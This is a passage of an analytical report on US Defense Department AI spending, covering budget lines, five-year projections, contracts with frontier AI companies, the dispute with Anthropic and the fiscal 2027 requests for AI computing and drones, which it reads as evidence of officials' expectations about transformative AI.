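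Some program element titles are misleading. Funding for "Department of Defense (DoD) Unmanned System Common Development" fell from $41.3 million in fiscal 2024 to a request of $2.1 million for fiscal 2026, the same year that the Pentagon announced $13.4 billion for autonomous and remotely operated systems. DARPA replaced most of its research elements in fiscal 2026 with new ones such as "Emerging Opportunities" and "Effects". One of the elements that ended, Defense Research Sciences, was among the three largest sources of basic AI research that Konaev and colleagues had identified. DARPA's total request rose to $4.9 billion, but anyone tracking its AI work by program element would have to start again.

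### The Army's AI research

The Army is easier to follow because its three research elements with AI in their titles continued through fiscal 2026. They cover successive stages, from basic science to technology nearly ready for a prototype. The amounts are again in millions of dollars, from the same lists.

| Element | 2023 final | 2024 request | 2024 final | 2025 request | 2025 enacted | 2026 request |
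|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic research (0601601A) | 8.0 | 10.7 | 10.2 | 10.3 | 10.3 | 7.0 |
| Applied research (0602180A) | 15.5 | 24.1 | 23.7 | 20.3 | 20.3 | 13.7 |
| Advanced technology (0603040A) | 6.2 | 13.2 | 23.9 | 18.3 | 30.3 | 20.5 |
| Total | 29.6 | 48.0 | 57.8 | 48.9 | 60.9 | 41.2 |

The three elements grew before ChatGPT could have affected the plans, and the requests were nearly flat from fiscal 2024 to 2025. Both patterns match the larger counts. In fiscal 2026, the year the Pentagon first promoted its autonomy total, the request for these AI elements fell 16 percent from the previous request, while the Army's request for all early-stage research fell about 9 percent.

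The whole reduction was only $7.6 million, which a single research manager's decision could explain, so it is weak evidence of what the Pentagon's leaders thought. The Army also started new elements that year for drones launched from other aircraft and vehicles, and these may include AI work that used to be in the older elements. Still, the cut counts somewhat against the view that the fiscal 2026 request reflected a sudden belief in AI itself, because officials who thought the military needed its own scientific advances would be expected to favor basic research. The cut fits better with a preference for buying drones soon and leaving AI research to companies.

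### A flat five-year projection

With its fiscal 2025 request, the Pentagon projected spending on the CDAO's main element of $380.9 million for fiscal 2026, $378.9 million for 2027, $383.3 million for 2028 and $392.9 million for 2029, according to HigherGov. The Pentagon's lists of research programs confirm the element's history up to the fiscal 2025 request but contain no later years, so the projections here come only from HigherGov's copy. That copy mislabels the $615.2 million requested for fiscal 2024 as enacted, which is a reason for some caution about its other figures.

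The projections are the nearest thing in the unclassified budget to an official forecast for the Pentagon's AI office. They imply growth of about 1.4 percent a year from the fiscal 2025 request, below the Federal Reserve's 2 percent inflation target, so funding for the office's main program element would buy slightly less each year until 2029. Officials prepared the figures in 2023 and early 2024, after the release of GPT-4. They cover the years in which Aschenbrenner expected a government AGI project to start. Taken at face value, the projections fit a view of AI as ordinary software and conflict with an expectation of transformative AI before 2030.

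Officials may not have meant the five-year projections as a forecast. Analysts who prepare a request spend most of their effort on the first year, because it is the only one Congress will fund, and they can fill in later years by adding a little for inflation. A series that changes by between −0.5 and +2.5 percent a year looks more like a placeholder than a considered judgment about AI.

Even a placeholder contains some information, because the Pentagon also uses five-year plans to reserve money for large costs it can foresee years ahead, such as submarines. Leaders who were sure that AI spending would have to multiply by 2028 would have good reason to reserve money for it before the money went to other programs. However, they might not know which program element to put it in, or they could have reserved it in a classified one.

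The later budget request is a stronger objection. The projection for this element in fiscal 2026 was $380.9 million, but a year later the Pentagon requested $9.2 million, 98 percent less. The projection was much more accurate as a forecast for the office as a whole. Without the new "Enterprise Platforms" element, the CDAO's combined discretionary request for fiscal 2026 was level with the year before, as the flat projection implied. If that element belongs to the CDAO, the projection missed an increase of about half.

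A rough calculation, again with invented numbers, illustrates how much a flat projection for this element should change a reader's estimate. Suppose leaders who expect transformative AI within ten years would leave the element flat 70 percent of the time, because they would put the extra money elsewhere or add it later, and leaders without that expectation would leave it flat 90 percent of the time. A reader who was 20 percent confident that leaders had this expectation should then lower that confidence to about 16 percent. Flat projections across every AI-related element, with no money reserved for computing or model security, would justify a much larger change, but confirming that pattern would require the later-year figures for hundreds of elements, including the classified ones.

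## Contracts for access to frontier AI models

The Pentagon pays companies such as OpenAI and Google for access to their frontier models, mostly through contracts that have no budget line of their own. These contracts show what officials bought once they had money to spend, so they are a useful check on the budget requests. The table lists the Pentagon's main steps toward using frontier models.

| Step | Largest amount announced | Known commitments | Account | Main tasks |
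|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task Force Lima, August 2023 | None known | None known | Unknown | Studying uses of generative AI |
| AI Rapid Capabilities Cell, December 2024 | $100 million planned | Unknown | Research, fiscal 2024 and 2025 | Pilots, computing, awards to small companies |
| Agreements with four AI companies, June and July 2025 | $800 million in combined ceilings | About $6 million, leaving out Google | Research, fiscal 2025 | Prototypes for combat and administration |
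| GenAI.mil, December 2025 | None known | Unknown | Unknown, possibly Google's agreement | AI assistants for unclassified work |

### From a task force to four agreements

The Pentagon set up Task Force Lima about nine months after ChatGPT's release to work out how it could use generative AI (models that produce text, images or code). The task force spent a year studying hundreds of possible uses, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon sunsets generative AI task force, launches rapid capabilities cell*. It sorted them into 15 areas, some military, such as command and control, and others administrative, such as finance and health records.

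In December 2024 the CDAO replaced the task force with the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell, which it ran with the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office based in Silicon Valley. Radha Plumb, who led the CDAO at the time, said the Pentagon planned to spend $100 million on the cell's first efforts: $40 million for small companies, $35 million for four pilots of frontier models with military commands, $20 million for computing and test environments, and $5 million for experiments with users.

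The $100 million came from research funds for fiscal 2024 and 2025. The Pentagon had sent Congress its fiscal 2025 request nine months before it announced the cell, so officials most likely found the money in existing research programs. They could have waited to request it in the fiscal 2026 budget, so the decision not to wait suggests some urgency. But the amount was less than 3 percent of the $3.6 billion the Pentagon had requested for AI for those two years.

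Much larger figures appeared in the summer of 2025. The CDAO (2025) announced on 14 July that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI would each get an agreement with a $200 million ceiling, though OpenAI had received its agreement a month earlier. The ceilings total $800 million, but Breaking Defense (2025) pointed out that the Pentagon would spend that much only if it used every option in all four agreements, which it had not promised to do.

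The Pentagon committed about 1 percent of the ceiling when it signed. According to HigherGov, OpenAI and Anthropic each got $1,999,998 from the same fiscal 2025 research account. EnvZone's *AIQ Phase Secures $200M Defense Agreement to Build Next-Gen AI Capabilities* (2025) gives identical terms for AIQ Phase LLC, which appears to be the company through which xAI signed. If Google's terms were the same, the Pentagon committed about $8 million in all.

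The OpenAI record had hardly changed by 31 March 2026. The agreement had been extended by a year, to June 2027, and its potential value had risen by one dollar. By then OpenAI had agreed to put its models on classified networks and to send engineers to work with military units. Another contract may have paid for this work, or the public record may be incomplete. One of these explanations is more likely than the work having cost the Pentagon almost nothing, because engineers are expensive.

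The Pentagon also buys from OpenAI outside the company's $200 million agreement. In October 2025 Cyber Command, which runs military operations in computer networks, committed $3.5 million to OpenAI for "AI platform training", according to HigherGov. That is more than the recorded commitment under the $200 million agreement.

### A purchase without a budget line

None of the CDAO's program elements in the fiscal 2024 to 2026 requests was specifically for access to frontier models. The nearest equivalent is a "Frontier AI initiative" within Alpha-1, the element for shared AI services. According to HigherGov, the initiative works with generative AI companies and military commands, sets criteria for new pilots, and helps the rest of the department buy models. This description probably comes from the fiscal 2026 request, because it appears next to the data-labeling work that was new that year.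 The initiative is only part of one Alpha-1 project, so the element's whole request of $582.6 million would badly overstate what the Pentagon planned to spend on model access.

The Pentagon also gets models through other companies' products. The CDAO's announcement mentions an Army service, run by the company Ask Sage, that lets headquarters staff choose among models. It also mentions models built into existing software, including the Advana data platform and the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir supplies for military operations.

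Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic's Claude was the only frontier model available on the military's classified systems, through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir. The Pentagon had been using a government version of Claude on partners' platforms since March 2025, four months before it signed its own agreement with Anthropic. The most sensitive known use of a frontier model was therefore part of a contractor's product, and its cost would not appear separately in the budget or in Anthropic's agreement.

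### GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil is a website where Pentagon staff can use commercial AI models for unclassified work. It opened in December 2025 with a version of Gemini that Google Cloud (2025) offered to 3 million military and civilian personnel. According to Fortune (2026), the Pentagon announced on 31 August 2026 that it was adding ChatGPT and xAI's Grok, and that the site had 1.7 million users. That is more than half the workforce, though the figure would overstate regular use if it includes people who tried the site once.

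The price of GenAI.mil does not appear to be public. eWeek's *Pentagon Deploys Google’s Gemini AI to 3 Million Workers* traces the site to Google's agreement with the Pentagon, which is capped at $200 million. Even if the Pentagon had spent all of that on GenAI.mil, it would have paid about $67 for each of the 3 million people with access.

The budget's long lead time also matters less when the Pentagon buys access as a service, because a supplier can replace the model without a new budget request. Google, for example, added a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro in April 2026, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon adds Google’s latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars* (2026). The Pentagon can therefore get access to much better AI while its budget stays flat.

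Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth told staff that GenAI.mil would make every one of them "more efficient and impactful", according to the Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*. An employer might say the same of any good office software. Some staff found that the site did less than the same companies' commercial products. One official told Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, that 20 minutes with Claude at home accomplished as much as four hours on government systems. The official complained that GenAI.mil could not connect to an email inbox and that users could not build agents, programs in which a model carries out a task over many steps. The Pentagon was already teaching sailors in Hawaii to build agents that July, so access to these features may have varied.

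If the official's estimate is roughly right, much of the value of a frontier model depends on connecting it to the systems where people work. That integration is often more work than buying the license, and money for it could be in almost any software program's budget.

### Price and value

The four agreements were tiny compared with the defense budget. Their combined ceiling of $800 million over two years is 0.09 percent of the $849.8 billion that the Pentagon requested for fiscal 2025 alone, the year that funded the first installments. The roughly $6 million in known commitments is 0.0007 percent of that request. The combined ceiling is also less than a tenth of the $9 billion ceiling on the Pentagon's main contract for commercial cloud computing.

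The agreements were also small for the companies. Anthropic had raised more than $60 billion from investors by March 2026, half of it in the previous month, according to Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026). The $200 million ceiling on its agreement is about a third of 1 percent of that. By Wachter and Wachter's count, Google's parent company, Alphabet, and four other large technology companies spent $381 billion on capital investments in 2025, or about $1 billion a day. At their maximum, the four agreements together would have covered about 18 hours of that spending.

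As with other software, the price of access is weak evidence of how much officials expected the models to matter, because four companies were competing for the Pentagon's business and each could serve another customer at little cost compared with training a model.

Companies may also charge very little at first to win a customer who will spend more later. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the whole government, announced that Anthropic would offer Claude to all three branches for $1 (GSA 2025). That price doesn't show how much officials valued Claude. An official who expected transformative AI would have accepted the offer, and so would one who wanted help with memos, so accepting it is little evidence of whether officials expected transformative AI (the likelihood ratio is close to 1).

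Larger commitments would have been more informative about officials' expectations for AI. If the Pentagon had committed the full $800 million at signing, officials would have had to take the money from other programs and explain why they needed so much capacity. The low ceilings and much lower commitments are consistent with a cautious trial, which is how Denford and colleagues described federal AI contracting as a whole.

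### What the Pentagon wanted besides the models

The Pentagon's contract notices describe the work broadly, as prototypes for "warfighting and enterprise domains", which could mean almost anything the department does. OpenAI gave more modest examples: helping military families get health care, making data on weapons purchases easier to use, and defending computer networks.

The CDAO put more emphasis on agents. An agent might read a maintenance report, check whether a spare part is in stock and draft an order for a person to approve. An organization that plans to delegate work this way expects more from AI than one that only wants a chatbot. But many companies had similar plans in 2025, including some that expected only ordinary productivity gains.

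The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) gives more detail, drawn from over 400 pages of documents that the site obtained by suing the Pentagon. All four companies agreed to brief the Pentagon on their models' performance and on "projections of future trends in frontier AI maturation". In return, they could receive briefings on military missions and on the Pentagon's plans for AI. The companies also agreed to join tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an imagined crisis, and to forecast the risks of upcoming models. The forecasts' stated purpose in the contracts is to help the Pentagon "avoid strategic surprise".

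These tasks resemble the evaluation and continuity planning expected from officials who anticipate transformative AI. Officials sure that AI would remain ordinary software would have little reason to ask for warnings about the next models. But the contracts refer to "near-term" models, use the same wording for all four companies, and might require no more than a few meetings a year. They show that someone at the CDAO took rapid progress seriously, but not that Hegseth or the President did.

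Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI engineer, objects to relying on the companies for such forecasts. She told The Intercept that their past forecasts had little evidence behind them and stressed dangers that suited the companies, such as an AI arms race. If she is right, officials who get their expectations from these briefings are partly repeating what their suppliers told them, so their later budget requests would be poor evidence of independent judgment about AI.

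The contract terms became more military in 2026. According to The Intercept, an amendment dated 27 February allowed OpenAI to place its engineers with combatant commands, the headquarters that run military operations. The Pentagon blacked out the amendment's whole section on oversight of the system. In Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the deal to use the company's models on classified networks ruled out domestic mass surveillance and required human responsibility for the use of force.

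Another document calls for versions of OpenAI's models with "minimal refusal rates", meaning they would rarely turn down a request. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) explains that the document's status is disputed. A government lawyer confirmed that it was the signed contract, then withdrew that confirmation. OpenAI said the document was a draft and that the company had rejected the wording about refusals, and the Pentagon said no active contract with OpenAI contains that wording. Even on OpenAI's account, the Pentagon had proposed it. Officials wanted a model that would do what they asked, which makes sense for any tool the military plans to use in combat, whether or not it is transformative.

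The contracts seem to have left gaps in the protection of model weights, though theory suggests that officials expecting transformative AI would make this protection a priority. In October 2026 Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed requiring large AI contractors to tell the Pentagon who has access to their weights and to report any theft within 72 hours. The bill would cover companies with AI deals worth at least $100 million (Vincent 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). The 2025 agreements have $200 million ceilings but only $2 million commitments, so whether they meet the threshold could depend on which figure counts as their worth.

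### The dispute with Anthropic

A dispute in 2026 gives some indication of how much officials would give up to keep a model, which contract prices can't show. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gives the fullest account. In fall 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most of them but kept two, which barred using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that all the Pentagon's contracts for AI services allow any lawful use.

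The Pentagon argued that military decisions belong to the government and that no supplier should be able to veto them. Officials told Axios that the military could not be expected to argue with a company over individual uses. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, later wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war.

Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that surveillance law did not anticipate what AI makes possible. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had never objected to any particular military operation. He also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

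On 24 February Hegseth told Anthropic's leaders that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" but that the Pentagon had many other suppliers. He gave them three days to accept his terms. He said that if they refused, he would either designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for companies whose products an adversary could sabotage, or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions. These threats imply opposite views of how much the Pentagon needed Claude, because the government has no reason to force a company to supply something it can easily do without.

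Hegseth chose the designation. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase them out. Anthropic sued and warned that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic had therefore risked far more than its Pentagon agreement was worth.

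The courts have disagreed. On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. The court also found that the company could not access or change Claude once the Pentagon had installed it. The ruling still left the Pentagon free to choose its AI suppliers. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under a different law, holding that the Secretary was responsible for weighing the risks of new technology. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted in late November that the court probably would.

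### How much the Pentagon depends on frontier models

Michael estimated that about 90 percent of the Pentagon's classified work with Claude had moved to other models by 10 September, and he expected the rest to follow by the end of the month. The Pentagon's deadline, 180 days after an order of 5 March, had passed on 1 September. A migration of nearly seven months is quick for military software, which suggests that Claude was useful but replaceable. Michael also said that Maven users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok much faster, though he had an obvious interest in calling the change a success.

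Michael conceded that the Pentagon had been wrong to be "solely reliant on one model". He said he would have thought so even without the dispute, because the leading company can change from month to month. In May 2026 the Pentagon signed agreements with eight companies for work on classified networks, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, which now runs Grok. Using several suppliers is a sensible precaution if officials expect AI to improve quickly and unpredictably. It also lowers prices and makes it easier to refuse a supplier's conditions, so officials with modest expectations would want it too.

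The Pentagon moved its classified work to other frontier models instead of going back to older software. It had used Claude in operations in Venezuela and Iran, according to Axios, and the appeals court referred to "vital AI technology" in an early order in the case. This is good evidence that officials consider frontier models necessary for some military work, though not any one company. But considering a technology necessary is far from expecting it to be transformative, since the military also could not easily do without satellite navigation or email.

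The dispute is harder to interpret as evidence about transformative AI. Officials who expected such AI soon would be reluctant to lose a leading developer, but they would also have a stronger reason not to let a private company restrict use of the technology. Hegseth's decision is consistent with either motive, and also with ordinary anger at a critic, which is closer to what the California court found.

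The government did not cut itself off from Anthropic completely. In April 2026, while the designation was in force, the company offered government agencies its new Mythos model for defending computer networks. The National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began using it, according to news reports that the California court cited. Officials may have been willing to make an exception for a model they thought other suppliers could not match.

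## The fiscal 2027 request for drones and government-owned AI computing

In April 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for $58.5 billion for AI and CJADC2, about 4 percent of its $1.45 trillion request for fiscal 2027. For fiscal 2025 it had asked for $3.2 billion for the two, about 0.4 percent of that year's request. The earlier requests did not indicate an increase on this scale, and the five-year projection for the CDAO's main program element was flat until 2029. A forecast of the fiscal 2027 request based on them would have been too low by a factor of about 18.

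Most of the new money depended on a reconciliation bill that Congress had not yet passed, so the increase is weaker evidence of changed expectations than its size suggests.

### The parts of the $58.5 billion

The Department of War's *Overview* (2026) lists four parts.

| Part | Amount |
|---|---|
| Government-owned AI computing | $46.0 billion |
| Applying AI in weapons, other systems and office work | $6.8 billion |
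| Maven Smart System and Joint Fires Network | $2.3 billion |
| AI research and development | $2.2 billion |
| Not itemized | About $1.2 billion |

The four parts add up to $57.3 billion, which is $1.2 billion less than the $58.5 billion total. Rounding could explain at most about $250 million of the gap, so officials probably left some smaller items off the list. Elsewhere in the same book, they call the whole amount an investment in AI, which overstates the AI share because much of CJADC2 is about sharing data.

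Without the computing plan, the request is $12.5 billion, almost four times the $3.2 billion for fiscal 2025. Part of that growth may come from counting existing AI spending more fully. The $6.8 billion covers AI for sensing, communication, maneuvering and business tasks, whether the Pentagon developed it or bought it. A definition that broad could include the AI inside a fighter's radar, the kind of spending that the comptroller's staff had found hard to add up two years earlier. Deltek's upper estimate for fiscal 2025 was $20.9 billion, so officials could have found several billion dollars of existing work to add.

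The Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for military operations, accounts for most of the $2.3 billion. The Joint Fires Network helps commanders match weapons to targets. The Pentagon wanted more than $1.5 billion to give more people access to Maven, according to PubKGroup's *DoD Wants More Than $2B in Fiscal 2027*. That amount is almost twice the combined ceiling of the four agreements with frontier AI companies. Maven includes frontier models, so some of the money might indirectly pay for them.

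The $2.2 billion for AI research is more than the Pentagon's whole AI request for fiscal 2025. Funding for early-stage research of all kinds would fall by 8 percent, to $25.7 billion, and basic research would fall from $2.4 billion to $2.1 billion. The Department of War attributes the decline partly to extra mandatory money in fiscal 2026, which let some projects start early. Without an earlier figure for AI research that uses the same definition, it is unclear whether officials protected AI research from the decline.

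The Pentagon also requested $2.4 billion in mandatory money for "AI-enabled deterrence". The details are classified, and the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) says only that the money would "accelerate disruptive capabilities". The amount is too large to be the missing $1.2 billion, so officials either counted it under another heading or left it out of the $58.5 billion. It could pay for a secret frontier model, cyberweapons or drone swarms, so the request is very weak evidence of what officials expect.

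Another $500 million in mandatory funding has a clearer purpose. It would go through Alpha-1, the CDAO's element for shared AI services, to automate work in intelligence reporting, cyber operations, manufacturing and maintenance. Officials would want these projects even if they thought of AI as ordinary software.

### What the computing money would buy

The Pentagon calls its computing plan the AI Arsenal or Sovereign AI Infrastructure. The plan has three levels: a central core for training models, regional computing centers in the United States and abroad near the military's combatant commands, and portable units in containers for forces in the field. The government would own only part of this infrastructure. Contractors would own and run some facilities, and the Pentagon could rent commercial capacity when demand is high.

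Officials justified the plan mainly as a way to stop wasting money. They wrote that the Pentagon buys graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run most AI models, in "fragmented, disconnected" clusters, which is inefficient and unaffordable. Buying for the whole government would give it more bargaining power. A Pentagon official gave a similar explanation in DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal*. The official also cited the White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan, which called for more AI infrastructure, but none of these explanations mentions AGI.

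Inefficient purchasing is a good reason to buy chips centrally, but it doesn't explain why the Pentagon would need $46.0 billion of computing. The savings from central purchasing depend on how much the Pentagon would otherwise have bought, and two years earlier it requested only $1.8 billion for all of AI. Officials must therefore have expected demand for computing to grow enormously, or wanted capacity well ahead of demand. The Department of War also states a more ambitious goal, to win an "AI arms race" and secure a permanent advantage for the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies.

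Officials who anticipate transformative AI soon would probably buy large government-owned clusters, but the design of these clusters is weaker evidence of that expectation. Regional centers and portable units are better suited to running finished models near their users than to training one enormous model. The training core could be for building a frontier model, or only for adapting commercial models to secret data. It is impossible to tell which from the public documents, because officials published neither the core's size nor its share of the money.

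The other signs are also ambiguous. The data centers would meet the government's standard for handling secret intelligence, which would help protect model weights from spies, but the Pentagon would want the same standard for any classified computer. Officials promised money for evaluating AI tools, but the aim is to drop poor models and field autonomous systems faster, rather than to look for dangerous abilities. The request also includes $14.3 million for equipment to keep the government running in an emergency. The details are classified, and no public information connects the equipment with AI.

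### How $29.5 billion and $4.2 billion fit into $46.0 billion

News reports gave different prices for the computing plan because they described different parts of it. DefenseScoop reported the $29.5 billion in procurement money for the office of the Secretary, which would pay for data centers at several sites and their first chips and supercomputers. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure* covers a separate $4.2 billion procurement line for the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs many of the Pentagon's networks. The same agency would get another $12.3 billion for operation and maintenance, bringing the total to $46.0 billion.

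The $12.3 billion received less attention, although it is more than a quarter of the plan. If the agency spent most of it on rented cloud services, private companies would own a substantial part of the "sovereign" infrastructure.

The Department of War's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Budget Estimates* (2026) justifies the largest part, $29.5 billion, with a single paragraph that appears in three places. The paragraph gives no number of chips or sites and no schedule. The same volume includes unit prices, contract dates and delivery dates for radiation detection equipment that cost about $5 million. A planned system normally has that kind of detail, so its absence suggests that officials chose the amount before they decided what to build. Some of the detail may be secret, but the Pentagon published a construction amount for a missile-warning radar in the same request.

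The five-year projection also shows no sign of a continuing buildup. The budget line that contains the $29.5 billion, which also funds several unrelated programs, falls to $190 million in fiscal 2028, followed by $135 million in 2029, $438 million in 2030, and $420 million in 2031, for a four-year total of $1.2 billion. AI chips become outdated within a few years, so leaders who expected AI to keep growing in importance would have good reason to plan a second round of purchases.

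However, the projection seems to cover only discretionary money. For fiscal 2027 it lists $213 million and leaves out the $29.5 billion, so it may leave out later mandatory money as well. The Pentagon also describes the $46.0 billion as a multi-year investment, and some of it could still pay for chips in 2030. The projection is therefore only weak evidence that officials saw the plan as a single purchase.

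### The plan next to private investment

The Pentagon's $46.0 billion request is about 12 percent of what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle spent on capital investments in 2025, by Wachter and Wachter's count, and 6 percent of their forecast capital spending for 2026.

The comparison overstates the Pentagon's relative spending in two ways. The companies' totals are for one year, while the Pentagon could spend its money over several. If it took five years, as the 2025 reconciliation law allowed, it would spend about $9 billion a year. Capital spending also excludes running costs, so the closest equivalent is the $33.7 billion for procurement, about 16 days of the companies' spending. But the companies serve customers around the world, and $33.7 billion would buy a great deal of computing for a single customer, even a large one.

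The government seems to be planning to use companies' models on computers it controls. The plan would not let it overtake the private sector or take over the development of frontier models. Officials could make such a plan without expecting AGI, but they would have to expect the military to use AI far more than it did in 2025.

### The $53.6 billion for drones

The second large request was $53.6 billion for Drone Dominance, a program that the Pentagon divides into five parts.

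| Part | Amount | Share | What it would pay for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asset purchases | $16.9 billion | 31 percent | Uncrewed aircraft, boats, underwater craft and ground vehicles |
| Counter-drone systems | $14.4 billion | 27 percent | Interceptors and other defenses at more than 250 sites |
| Contested logistics | $13.5 billion | 25 percent | Leased sites, thousands of containers and commercial transport |
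| Collaborative autonomy | $4.5 billion | 8 percent | Software that lets machines work together |
| Force generation | $4.3 billion | 8 percent | Operators, planners, exercises and upkeep |

Collaborative autonomy is the part closest to AI. It includes "intent-based tasking", in which a person states a goal and the machines work out how to reach it. The $4.5 billion is nearly four times the $1.2 billion requested for autonomy software in fiscal 2026, but software's share of the total hardly changed, going from 9 percent of $13.4 billion to 8 percent of $53.6 billion. Almost all of the rest would go to machines, depots, people and defenses. Officials who had come to believe that better AI would decide the contest between drones might have raised software's share.

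All $53.6 billion would go through the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), the office that took over Replicator, the Biden administration's effort to buy thousands of cheap drones. DAWG received $225.9 million in fiscal 2026. Its fiscal 2027 request was $54.6 billion, including another $1 billion in discretionary money, an increase of 24,070 percent, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG*.

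That percentage mostly reflects officials' decision to put the money in DAWG's budget. Hurst, the acting comptroller, said the services would carry out many of the programs, and a separate task force leads the work on counter-drone systems. DAWG's budget would therefore grow about 242-fold, but the office itself would grow far less. Its discretionary request, which rose a little more than fourfold, is a better guide to the office's growth, though it too started from a small base.

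All of DAWG's money is in the research account, although much of it would buy equipment. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney of the Joint Staff explained that drone technology changes within weeks, so the Pentagon would buy small batches and keep improving them. But at the same briefing, recorded in the Department of War's *Honorable Jay Hurst and Lt. Gen. Steven Whitney Hold Press Briefing*, Hurst said that all the drone and counter-drone money was going into existing systems and technologies. According to the Congressional Research Service's figures, DAWG accounts for almost a sixth of the $343.7 billion requested for research. The growth of that account is therefore an unreliable sign of scientific ambition, because it includes a lot of spending on drones, containers and leased depots.

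### Autonomy on one definition

The Pentagon put its fiscal 2027 request for "autonomous and remotely operated systems" at $54.0 billion, about four times the $13.4 billion for fiscal 2026. That includes $39.2 billion for everything in the Drone Dominance program except counter-drone systems. The remaining $14.8 billion is only 10 percent more than the fiscal 2026 total, while the Pentagon's whole request grew by about 51 percent.

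Apart from Drone Dominance, autonomy's share of the Pentagon's request fell from 1.4 percent to 1.0 percent, and the ordinary budget shows no surge in autonomy spending. These figures may exaggerate the decline, because the $13.4 billion included an unknown amount of mandatory money and the $14.8 billion probably includes very little. Officials may also have moved some existing drone projects into the new program.

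Hurst gave reporters a different breakdown, with $53.6 billion for Drone Dominance and $21 billion for other drones, munitions and counter-drone technology. These add up to $74.6 billion, the same total as the written figures of $54.0 billion for autonomous systems and $20.6 billion for counter-drone systems. The two breakdowns overlap, so adding the $53.6 billion to the $54.0 billion would count $39.2 billion twice.

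DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* compares the new request with $13.4 billion for autonomous systems and $3.1 billion for counter-drone systems a year earlier, which implies a roughly 4.5-fold increase. Hurst called it a tripling but did not explain the figure. He may have been comparing the request with the Pentagon's actual fiscal 2026 funding, including money from the 2025 reconciliation law.

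### How much depends on reconciliation

The next table separates the mandatory money from the rest. The rows overlap because DAWG's money also appears in the totals for autonomous and counter-drone systems.

| Request | Total | Known mandatory part | Mandatory share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI and CJADC2 | $58.5 billion | $46.0 billion | 79 percent |
| Autonomous and remotely operated systems | $54.0 billion | $39.2 billion | 73 percent |
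| Counter-drone systems | $20.6 billion | $14.4 billion | 70 percent |
| DAWG | $54.6 billion | $53.6 billion | 98 percent |
| Whole Pentagon | $1,450 billion | $350 billion | 24 percent |

The mandatory share for AI could be a little higher. If the $58.5 billion also includes the money for AI-enabled deterrence and the $500 million for Alpha-1, then $48.9 billion of it, or 84 percent, is mandatory. The computing plan had no discretionary money.

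Other programs depended much less on reconciliation. The Pentagon requested $16.0 billion in discretionary money and $0.2 billion in mandatory money for the Columbia-class missile submarines, and it requested all $4.6 billion for the new Sentinel nuclear missile through the regular budget. If Congress approved the regular budget but reconciliation failed, the Pentagon would get funding for its submarines and missiles but not for its AI data centers.

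That difference partly reflects priorities, but it also has a practical explanation. A shipyard that loses a year's funding may lose workers it can't easily replace, while the Pentagon could build a data center a year later. Hurst said that officials had put high-priority items in the mandatory request for reasons that included how quickly some technologies change. Those items included missile interceptors, barracks repairs and Golden Dome, the President's planned missile shield.

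### What could explain the increase

The simplest explanation is that officials had changed their minds. The Cipher Brief's *The Pentagon’s $54 Billion Bet on Autonomous Warfare* takes this view, describing the DAWG request as a profound change in how the United States plans to fight. The evidence for this is good in the case of drones. Whitney pointed to Ukraine, where both sides use cheap drones on a large scale, and the purchases match that lesson, with many inexpensive machines, supplies to keep them running and defenses against enemy drones. Officials could have formed this expectation about weapons without any view on AGI.

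The computing plan is the best evidence that expectations about AI had changed. The services drew up their fiscal 2027 plans in 2025, when the Pentagon was signing its agreements with frontier AI companies, so officials had seen far more capable models than their counterparts had when preparing the fiscal 2024 request. The administration had also changed, and the new one may have had higher expectations than the old one. In that case, the earlier requests could have accurately reflected the expectations of the officials who wrote them and still have been useless for predicting this one.

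The timing also fits Aschenbrenner's forecast, but the amount fits less well. The $46.0 billion is less than 5 percent of the cost of the trillion-dollar cluster he predicted, and less than half of what a peak year of the Manhattan Project would cost today at the same share of GDP. The public plan also does not include gathering leading researchers at a secure site or keeping superintelligent systems under control.

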